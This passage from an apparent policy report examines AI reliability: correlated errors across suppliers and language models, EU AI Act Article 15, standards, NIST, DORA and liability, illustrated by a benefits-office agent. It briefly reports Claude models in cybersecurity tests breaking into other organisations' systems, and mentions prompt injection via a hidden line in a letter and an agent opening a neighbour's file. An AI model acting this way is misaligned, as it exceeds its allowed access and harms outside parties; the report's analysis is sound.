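| Three backups, 10% of downtime shared | 4.4 hours |

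If a tenth of the downtime has a common cause, adding a third supplier saves only about 11 minutes a year. Halving the downtime from shared causes saves more than two hours. An outage also has to be detected and the agent's requests redirected to the other supplier. If this failover doesn't work in one outage out of ten, the office loses roughly another 4.4 hours a year.

The fraction of downtime that two suppliers share is hard to measure. Suppose each supplier has about 22 two-hour outages a year. If the suppliers are independent, there is an 80% chance that a year will pass without an overlap. If 1% of their downtime is shared, joint downtime triples, but the chance of a year without an overlap is still 65%. A year without an overlap is therefore almost no evidence of independence. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli,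 NASA) concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. The vendor would learn more by listing what its two suppliers have in common, such as a cloud region, a login service or a network provider.

### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Backups can also help catch wrong answers. One way is to run several separately written versions of a program and have a voter accept the majority result. This works well if the versions make different mistakes.

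Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more.

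Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Four of the programmers shared the misconception that a program could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Rounding can make the two comparisons give different results in borderline cases. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching is an unlikely explanation. Some parts of the problem were probably harder than others.

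The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some of them of inaccuracy. But the researchers had originally concluded only that using several versions may still help, though less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

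Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,000 questions, most of which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. If this pattern continues, models will become less useful as backups for one another as their accuracy improves.

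That measure matters when a vendor uses disagreement between models to detect errors. If two models misread a pay slip differently, the software can send the claim to a caseworker, but if both read 400 dollars as 4,000, the software won't detect the error.

A panel of models can therefore be worth much less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. For k models whose errors have an average correlation r,

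effective number of independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven.

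Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the risk that all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 recent models from 21 providers and found that all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of questions. A standard statistical model of their correlations had predicted 2.3%. A vote among the 67 models could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the questions.

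### Two copies of one model

Many products use one agent to check another, and both often run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how independent such agents are. In 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, one agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked each agent's result against fixed rules. The first agent always used Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion weights. The second used the same model in a third of the tasks, a smaller model from the same company in another third, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

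When both agents used the same model, one failed on 39.4% of tasks and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. That is 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. This overlap could be partly because the second agent received the first one's bad work. But in smaller experiments where two agents with the same model never saw each other's output, both still failed on about 84% of the tasks where at least one did.

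Using a different model for the second agent helped somewhat. With Gemma as the second agent, both agents failed 79% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Choosing a model from a different company did not consistently help further.

When components tend to fail together, a chain that needs all of them succeeds more often than the product of their success rates predicts. If the office uses the same model for both agents and needs both to succeed, independent failures would give it a 38% success rate, but the observed rate was 60%. If it needs only one agent to succeed, this overlap in failures removes most of the benefit of having two.

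Suppose the office's agent gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong, a second copy also gets 50 wrong, and their errors overlap as much as in the experiment. Both copies would be wrong on about 47 of the same claims, so comparing their answers would reveal only about three of the first agent's 50 errors. If the errors were independent, the comparison would reveal 47 or 48. The models in the experiment were small and failed often, so the overlap might be different for the stronger model that a vendor would probably use. The vendor can measure the overlap by running both copies on old claims and counting the errors they share.

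Voting among different models can protect a buyer who does not know which one is best. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read official web pages on nine chemicals and list the hazard warnings, ten times for each chemical. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made seven in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. A majority vote was wrong once in 90. The vote did much better than the Qwen model and no better than GPT-5-mini alone, although nine chemicals are too few to tell whether the vote and GPT-5-mini differ in reliability.

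The voter, which combines the models' answers, can fail too, and adding models does not make it more reliable. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a voter that fails 5% of the time would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. In the benefits office, the voter might be a caseworker who decides whenever two models disagree, and who has less time for each decision as disagreements increase.

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for shared weaknesses and change the design, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. The simple income-checking program that the office could keep ready for outages would probably be a better check on a language model than a second language model. People may also be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes, though the comparison favours people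 because their own majority defined the right answer.

### Failures that no single component explains

A system can also fail when each part does roughly what its designers expected. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a technician who asks an AI assistant how to repair a machine. The search tool finds a real but outdated procedure, the language model summarises it correctly but presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The error goes unnoticed because nobody was assigned to check the procedure's date.

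In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, a misconfiguration connected Claude models to the open internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later also found biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. An isolated network would have prevented the harm, and a more cautious model probably would have too.

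Testing parts separately is a poor way to find combinations of failures. Pan and colleagues therefore look for failures at four levels: the technical components, the agent's cycle of steps, its conduct (such as staying within its permissions), and the wider network of agents and people who supervise it. One incident can involve all four. They also recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a model, tool, instruction or workflow changes.

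### When AI and the power grid need each other

In the calculations so far, dependence is assumed to run in one direction, from the agent down to the electricity supply. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that dependence between AI and critical infrastructure increasingly runs both ways. AI needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, and operators of power grids, transport and communications networks are starting to rely on AI for their core work.

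Suppose a power company can restore electricity after a storm in three hours with an AI tool, and in ten hours without it. The data centre that runs the tool has fuel for two days. But the batteries in the local telephone network last only two hours, and after that the engineers can't reach the tool, although it is still running. By then they have done two-thirds of the work. The last third takes 3.3 hours without the tool, so the power cut lasts 5.3 hours.

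Water can create a similar loop. Many data centres use water for cooling, water pumps need electricity, and a water company might use an AI system to control the pumps. Each company could have a reasonable emergency plan that assumes the other services will keep working.

AI can also disturb the grid it depends on, as when the Virginia data centres switched to backup power together. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) notes that the grid was not built for such rapid changes in demand. Many AI tasks can run at another time or place, so ITIF wants policymakers to encourage data centres to use less electricity when the grid is under stress. That would help with shortages but not with a sudden disconnection.

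Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace some of the people who could step in when something goes wrong. Their recommendations to companies and to federal and state governments adapt established practices for introducing new technology into critical systems. They want these safeguards in place before AI becomes so deeply embedded that fixing problems would be unreasonably expensive, and they think the current investment boom is strong enough to bear the extra burden.

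Some early precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, since nobody yet knows which uses of AI will matter most. But a utility can remove its manual controls later if it doesn't need them, whereas it can't quickly replace operators it has dismissed.

Other proposals are compatible with this. According to Utility Dive, security agencies from the United States and six allied countries advise infrastructure operators to assess whether they need AI, govern the models they use and build in fail-safes. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026) makes 18 recommendations to the US government and argues that keeping essential services running should be a central aim of AI security policy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants the government to designate AI itself as critical infrastructure, partly because existing arrangements do not manage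 risks that affect the whole sector. Designation would give the sector access to federal security help, but SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because several departments already have a role in AI policy.

### The case for governing components

Most of these proposals concern power companies and other large operators. A county benefits office has less expertise and less influence over its suppliers. One response is to set minimum requirements for the components that such offices buy, including models and cloud services, and have someone check them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

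- **Outsiders can be harmed.** The claimant did not choose the model that misread her pay slip, and the organisations that Claude broke into had no part in Anthropic's tests.
- **Deployers cannot inspect what they buy.** Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement linking the two. An office could have bought one as a backup for the other.
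- **Suppliers do not bear the full loss.** Suppose a fault would cost claimants 10 million dollars in missed payments, and the laboratory could prevent it for 2 million. If the laboratory would owe its customers only 500,000 dollars in credits, it saves money by leaving the fault in place.
- **Shared components spread faults.** Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the difference is error.

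If all four premises are true, the supplier can often fix a fault but has too little reason to, and the people harmed by the fault, who have good reason to want it fixed, may not know that it exists. The premises do not apply equally to every component. A chip that crashes harms its owner most, and the owner notices at once, so outside rules are less necessary for crashes than for silent errors.

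### Would other remedies be enough?

Rules for the finished system are necessary, but they work better when suppliers have duties too. Some would regulate only the finished system, making the office answerable for its decisions and letting it decide how to check its suppliers. This approach judges components where they are used, and no test of a single component would have caught the maintenance assistant's mistake. But it doesn't make the office any more able to inspect the model. Suppose a model fault causes one wrongful refusal in every 100,000 claims. An office with 10,000 claims a month sees one case every ten months and will probably treat it as a random error. Across 500 such offices, there are 50 cases a month, enough for somebody to notice the pattern if the offices have to report errors and the laboratory has to investigate them.

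Contracts can provide some of the missing information, such as notice of changes. They do least to address harm to outsiders such as the claimant, who has no say in them. A county office whose bill is 4,000 dollars a month also cannot easily persuade a large laboratory to accept liability for 10 million dollars of missed payments. A government that buys for all its offices together would have more bargaining power, which might be enough for some components.

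Insurance can make careless suppliers pay more and can compensate people if the policy covers them. It works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a 1% chance a year of losing a million dollars. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about 10 million dollars in a typical year and almost never more than 20 million. If all the offices use the same model and a fault in it would affect them all, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and a billion dollars in the other. It would have to hold far more capital, charge much more or exclude shared faults from the policy. Insurers also need to know which components their customers share, and a rule requiring suppliers to disclose this would help.

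Competition improves qualities that buyers can compare, such as published scores for resisting hidden instructions, more than qualities they can't see. The nine-model panel and the small benefit of changing vendors in the agent experiment suggest that competition also hasn't made models fail differently. Each developer gains from making its model more accurate but gains little from making its model's errors differ from those of its rivals.

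Rules for components also cost money, but they can save money too. If a proper examination of a model costs $1 million and 2,000 offices use the model, the cost is $500 per office. If each office ran its own weaker test for $20,000, the total would be $40 million. For a component with three customers, separate tests would be cheaper, at $60,000 in total. Fixed costs also weigh most on small suppliers and could drive them out, leaving customers dependent on even fewer companies. Requirements should therefore depend on how many people a fault could affect. Volunteers who publish a free package can't pay for an audit, so the vendor that sells a product containing the package should have the duty to check it.

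Uniformity is the more serious worry, because a rule that requires every supplier to use the same safeguard can create a new common cause of failure. If all laboratories had to install the same filter against hidden instructions, an attacker who got past it once could attack them all. Uniformity also arises without rules, as with the similar settings in the Virginia data centres. A rule can avoid adding to it by specifying a result, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, and letting suppliers choose how to achieve it. It could also require each supplier to disclose the base model, cloud regions and main software packages behind its product, so that an office looking for a backup does not buy the same model twice under different names.

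## What laws and standards require

None of the main AI laws sets a maximum rate of successful attacks or wrongful refusals. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a result. Article 15 requires providers to make systems the Act classes as high-risk accurate, robust and secure, but it doesn't specify how accurate, robust or secure they must be.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that has its own safety law, such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I), or because it serves a sensitive purpose, such as hiring or law enforcement (Annex III). Annex III also covers deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so if the benefits office were in an EU country, its vendor would have to meet Article 15.

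### Article 15 clause by clause

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15(4) sounds stricter because it requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) treat the first phrase as a general principle and the second as its meaning for robustness, so the appropriate level of robustness is the highest possible one. But other articles take account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and allow some risk to remain.

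Suppose the vendor could cut the office's wrongful refusals from 20 a month to eight by reading every pay slip with two different programs, or to two by having a person retype every slip. The second program is cheap, so a vendor that didn't use it would struggle to claim that its agent is as resilient as possible. Retyping 10,000 slips at three minutes each would take 500 hours a month, and it is unclear from Article 15 whether the vendor has to do that.

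The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues suggest that consistency could mean low variance over time. By that measure, an agent that decides 95% of claims correctly every month is more consistent than one that decides 97%, 91% and 97% correctly over three months, although both average 95%. Like the newer definitions of robustness, this measure needs to be paired with a minimum level of performance. The lifecycle might cover only the years of use, or everything from design to decommissioning.

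Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. The provider chooses the metrics. Testers often measure robustness as a drop in accuracy, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a system can therefore look more robust under one accuracy metric than another.

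For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 test claims come from eligible people. With clear photographs, the agent approves 190 of those 200 claims and correctly refuses 760 of the other 800. With blurry photographs, it approves 160 and correctly refuses 780. The vendor could truthfully declare either that overall accuracy falls by one percentage point, from 95% to 94%, or that the share of eligible people approved falls by 15 points, from 95% to 80%.

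Article 15(4) also suggests achieving robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. A second copy of the same model would fit the wording, but two copies tend to fail on the same claims, so a fail-safe may be more useful. The guide to Article 15 by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, stresses that a system should be able to stop safely when something is abnormal or it is working outside set limits. The benefits agent could do this by passing a Polish pay slip to a caseworker instead of guessing.

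The same paragraph covers feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose the vendor retrains the agent every month on the office's final decisions. Of 1,000 eligible delivery workers, the agent wrongly refuses 120, and rushed caseworkers catch 24 of these errors. The other 96 enter the training data as correct refusals, so the next version may refuse more delivery workers. Providers must reduce this risk as far as possible, but only for systems that continue to learn. Nolte and colleagues point out that a fixed model can also change its own inputs, for example if delivery workers hear that the office refuses them and stop applying. They think Article 15(1) may still cover such cases.

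Article 15(5) covers attacks by unauthorised outsiders. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned data and models, adversarial examples, theft of confidential information and "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in law or research. Systems must be "resilient" to these attacks, whereas for faults they must be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues think the wording for attacks sets a slightly lower standard, which would make sense because a provider controls its own faults better than it controls attackers.

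One suggested test for whether a weakness is specific to AI is whether it would disappear if a rule-based program replaced the model. The hidden line in the landlord's letter is AI-specific by this test, because a program that only checks typed-in income wouldn't act on it. A tampered text-conversion package is not, because it would leak pay slips whichever program decided the claims. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, covers only AI-specific weaknesses and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards, so a vendor could follow it in full and still install the tampered package.

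Article 15 applies to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider should assess each component and then combine the results. This is a good way to find weak components, but the combined result will be too optimistic or too pessimistic if the provider doesn't know which components fail together.

### Later dates, and vendors that assess themselves

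These duties do not apply yet. The Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied them to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Its opening recitals mention problems caused by delays in the technical standards and in the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems.

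Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the legal requirements. For most Annex III uses, including benefits, the provider does this itself. It checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Some biometric systems need an outside body to take part, mainly where the provider hasn't fully followed harmonised standards. So do products whose own laws already require one, such as many medical devices.

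The benefits vendor would therefore assess its own agent. A national authority could investigate the vendor later and fine it up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The office must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent and, because it is a public body, assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the agent. If the office built its own agent, it would have to assess that agent itself.

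### A different rule for the model underneath

The laboratory's model falls under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide "adequate" cybersecurity.

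Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make these models robust to accidents, such as noisy data or distribution shift. They suspect this resulted from political negotiations, since general-purpose models were not in the first draft of the Act. They also ask whether "adequate" security is a lower standard than "appropriate" security. It probably is not, because the French, German, Italian and Spanish versions each use a single word for both.

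If the model misreads fortnightly pay slips, the vendor is responsible under Article 15, while the laboratory, which is better placed to fix the model, has no robustness duty of its own. Article 25 partly closes this gap by requiring suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. This duty covers the laboratory but not the volunteers who publish a free text-conversion package.

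Large developers can also sign a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines the code's rules on who inside a company handles systemic risk. The company has to assign four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could help the company catch a dangerous model before release. This part of the code doesn't require the company to make anyone responsible for errors that are not systemic risks, such as a misread pay slip.

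### The robustness standard that does not exist yet

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies and cites them in the Official Journal if it approves them. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission specified in its request that this presumption extends only to the requirements the standard covers.

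The AI standards were originally due on 30 April 2025, according to Nolte and colleagues. That month, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that the work would probably run into 2026. The first standard to arrive was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal.

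CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes requirements for setting up and maintaining a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to organise its work. A vendor could follow the standard fully, with a written procedure for testing its agent on blurry photographs and a named person in charge of it, and still sell an agent that misreads them.

The robustness standard has a more confusing history. In May 2025, it was half of a project called "Accuracy and robustness", Part 2 of the 18229 series. Comments on that draft closed in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body's entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*. By July, Part 2 was about transparency, and a list of major standards in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, included no part on robustness. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness is Part 5, which has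 a starting date of 4 August 2026 according to the German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN still lists the draft of Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below that title describes transparency.

That start was 16 months before Article 15 begins to apply to the benefits office. The cybersecurity draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and its publication is planned for January 2027, eight months later. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to legal effect. At the same pace, the robustness draft would have to go out for comment by early January 2027 to be ready in time, and vendors would still need months to apply it. The experts can reuse work from the combined draft, so the standard could be ready in time, but this looks unlikely.

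Without a cited standard, vendors must justify their own methods. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. In the meantime, AESIA's non-binding guide advises vendors to choose metrics and thresholds for their own systems and document them. In its example, an AI-controlled insulin pump must keep every dose within the manufacturer's limits however its inputs vary. The guide's December 2025 version names the old Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness, but the current Part 2 covers transparency.

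Private bodies will decide how large a drop in accuracy is acceptable, although this is partly a political question. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the standards work and that the public could not see whom the experts worked for. In August the European Commission told the group that it did not directly receive agendas and minutes, or hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission has seven representatives on the committee, who advise but cannot vote, and it reviews each finished standard.

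In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She considered the review meaningful and found that the Commission was working to involve more of civil society, but she asked it to press the standards bodies to be more open. Openness matters most for people like the claimant, because a vendor can send an expert to the committee, while her advocates may not learn which companies wrote the test that the vendor's agent has to pass.

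### NIST, the American states and South Korea

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and sets no pass marks, but it covers more of the benefits system than Article 15 does. Under its "govern" function, the office would plan for the failure of a supplier's data or AI system. Under "map", it would record what the agent cannot reliably do, and under "measure", it would show that the agent is reliable and can fail safely. "Manage" includes monitoring pre-trained models and being able to switch the system off.

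NIST's framework is voluntary, but it can still have legal effects. The office could write it into the vendor's contract. Under Texas's AI law, a company can defend itself by showing that it broadly follows the framework and found the violation through its own internal review. NIST is revising the framework. In its *AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns reliability directly. An office that wants to check whether the agent works equally well for different groups may find less help in the new version.

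Three US states have binding laws for developers of the largest AI models. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

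California law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-run cyberattack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. A model fault that cost benefits claimants 10 million dollars in missed payments would not qualify, because the loss would be a hundredth of that amount and the incident would not be one of the covered kinds. These laws might prevent a disaster, but they were not written to address faults in handling benefits claims.

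South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. It treats decisions by public bodies about eligibility for public services as "high-impact", so the benefits agent would be covered. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars), which may well be less than the vendor would spend on retesting its agent. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year.

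### What banks can demand of their suppliers

Europe's financial rules cover compute and the supply chain in much more detail. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave a supplier they depend on. For critical functions, the contract must include precise numerical performance targets, which the firm and the supplier set themselves.

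DORA sets numerical thresholds and deadlines for reporting incidents. One threshold is two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function, and another is an effect on more than 10% of a service's clients. An incident that crosses two such thresholds is generally "major", and the bank must then send a first report within four hours of classifying it and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. A seven-hour outage that stopped all claims at the benefits office would qualify as major if the office were a bank.

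European regulators also supervise the most important suppliers directly. They choose them by how much damage a supplier's failure would do and how easily its customers could replace it. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no specialised AI laboratory. The regulators can inspect these companies and make recommendations. If a supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it. This threat is weakest against the suppliers that banks rely on most, because cutting one off could cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

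DORA gives a public benefits office none of these rights, though the office may rent from the same cloud provider. It could ask for the same contract terms, such as an exit plan and numerical targets, but one county has less leverage than a banking sector that must ask for them by law.

### Paying for the harm

Liability law makes someone compensate the victim after harm has occurred. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The victim must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Both the maker of the product and the maker of a defective component can be liable, so a victim could claim against the laboratory that developed an AI model as well as the vendor whose product uses it. If a defendant refuses to obey a court order to disclose relevant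 evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Article 15 could be such a rule, but a victim relying on it would have to show that the agent's robustness was below an "appropriate" level, which nobody has defined.

The directive does not help most claimants who are wrongly refused, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Going 90 days without food money would therefore be covered only if it made somebody ill. The Commission proposed a second directive to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

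Ordinary civil law can sometimes fill the gap. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt, who was flying after a grandmother's death, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page on its website stated. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal rejected this argument because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

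The decision does not bind other courts, but it is hard to dispute its reasoning that a company should not be able to disown what its chatbot tells customers. A public authority may be better protected. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a US government employee gave a disabled retiree wrong advice about how much he could earn, and he lost benefits by following it. The Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. A claimant who relied on the office's agent might lose for the same reason. If the agent wrongly refused her a benefit that the law entitles her to, her main remedy is an appeal.

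### Flexible words or fixed numbers

| Instrument | Model | Product | Compute | Supply chain | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | As part of a high-risk system | Yes | Only indirectly, through backup plans | Poisoned data and pre-trained components | None for performance |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Largest models; no duty on accidental faults | No | Security of the model's infrastructure | No | Training size, to decide which models are covered |
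| EN 18286 | Indirectly | Provider's procedures | Indirectly | Indirectly | None for performance |
| NIST framework | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Largest models, severe risks | No | No | No | Company or model size; reporting deadlines |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Largest models | High-impact uses | No | No | Training size |
| DORA | If a financial firm buys it as a service | If a financial firm buys it as a service | Yes | Yes | Outage length and clients affected, for reporting |
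| Product Liability Directive | As a component | Yes | If it is part of the product | Makers of components | None for performance |

The numbers in these instruments determine which companies have duties and when they must report, but none limits how often an AI system may be wrong.

There are good reasons not to set numerical limits in law. A single limit cannot suit both a filter for children's videos and a detector of shoplifters. Limits also go out of date. On Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions, a legal limit of 5% would have been demanding when Claude Opus 4.8 was released and lax by the release of Opus 5. A requirement such as "as resilient as possible" becomes stricter as technology improves, without new legislation.

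A fixed limit on errors can rule out a system that would reduce them. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse one in 100 eligible claims and an AI agent wrongly refuses one in 300. If the law allowed at most one in 500, the office could not use the agent. With 6,000 eligible claims a month, caseworkers would wrongly refuse 60, while the agent would have wrongly refused 20.

Flexible wording has a serious weakness, however, when vendors assess themselves, because the vendor decides what "appropriate" means and then finds that its agent meets the definition. An authority that disagrees has to argue case by case, probably against a company that knows the system better. A numerical threshold is easier to enforce, and with one, an honest vendor also knows when it has done enough.

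The SNAP payment error rate usefully counts mistakes whether a person or a machine made them, but it leaves out wrongful refusals. A limit on wrongful refusals alone would also be inadequate, because an agent that approved everybody would meet it. A benefits agent needs a limit on each kind of error, and separate limits for each large group of claimants. Otherwise, good results for people with ordinary pay slips could keep the overall error rate within the limit even if results for delivery workers were bad.

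Numerical limits are most practical for narrow tasks with known right answers, and deciding benefits claims is largely such a task. A ministry could set limits for benefits agents, compare them with what caseworkers achieve and revise them every year, while Article 15 stayed flexible. It would also have to decide how many test claims a vendor needs to show that its agent meets a limit. Setting limits would be much harder for general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything people will use them for. Requiring their developers to publish results under stated conditions is more realistic.

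## What tests, field records and audits can show

The number of test cases a vendor needs depends on what it wants to claim about its system. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope and evidence. "Our agent is 99% reliable" lacks all three, which a vendor could supply by writing "In a test on 3,000 old claims with English or Spanish pay slips, the agent wrongly refused six eligible people."

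The definition of failure should cover how the agent works as well as what it decides. If the agent opens a neighbour's file to guess a claimant's income, Pan and colleagues would still count a failure even if the guess is right. They count it as a success when an agent notices that it lacks information and passes the claim to a person. Because an agent that passed on every claim would then have a perfect record, the office should also limit how many claims the agent may pass on.

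A test result applies to the model, instructions, tools and data that the vendor tested, and it may no longer hold once any of them changes. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend retesting the affected parts after every change. Engineers can often work out which parts those are in ordinary software, but this is harder with a language model, because a new sentence about pay slips in the agent's instructions might also change how the agent processes landlords' letters.

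### Three thousand clean claims

Suppose the agent decides 3,000 test claims without an error. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. With independent failures at a constant rate p, the chance of n clean claims is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this chance at 5%:

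(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

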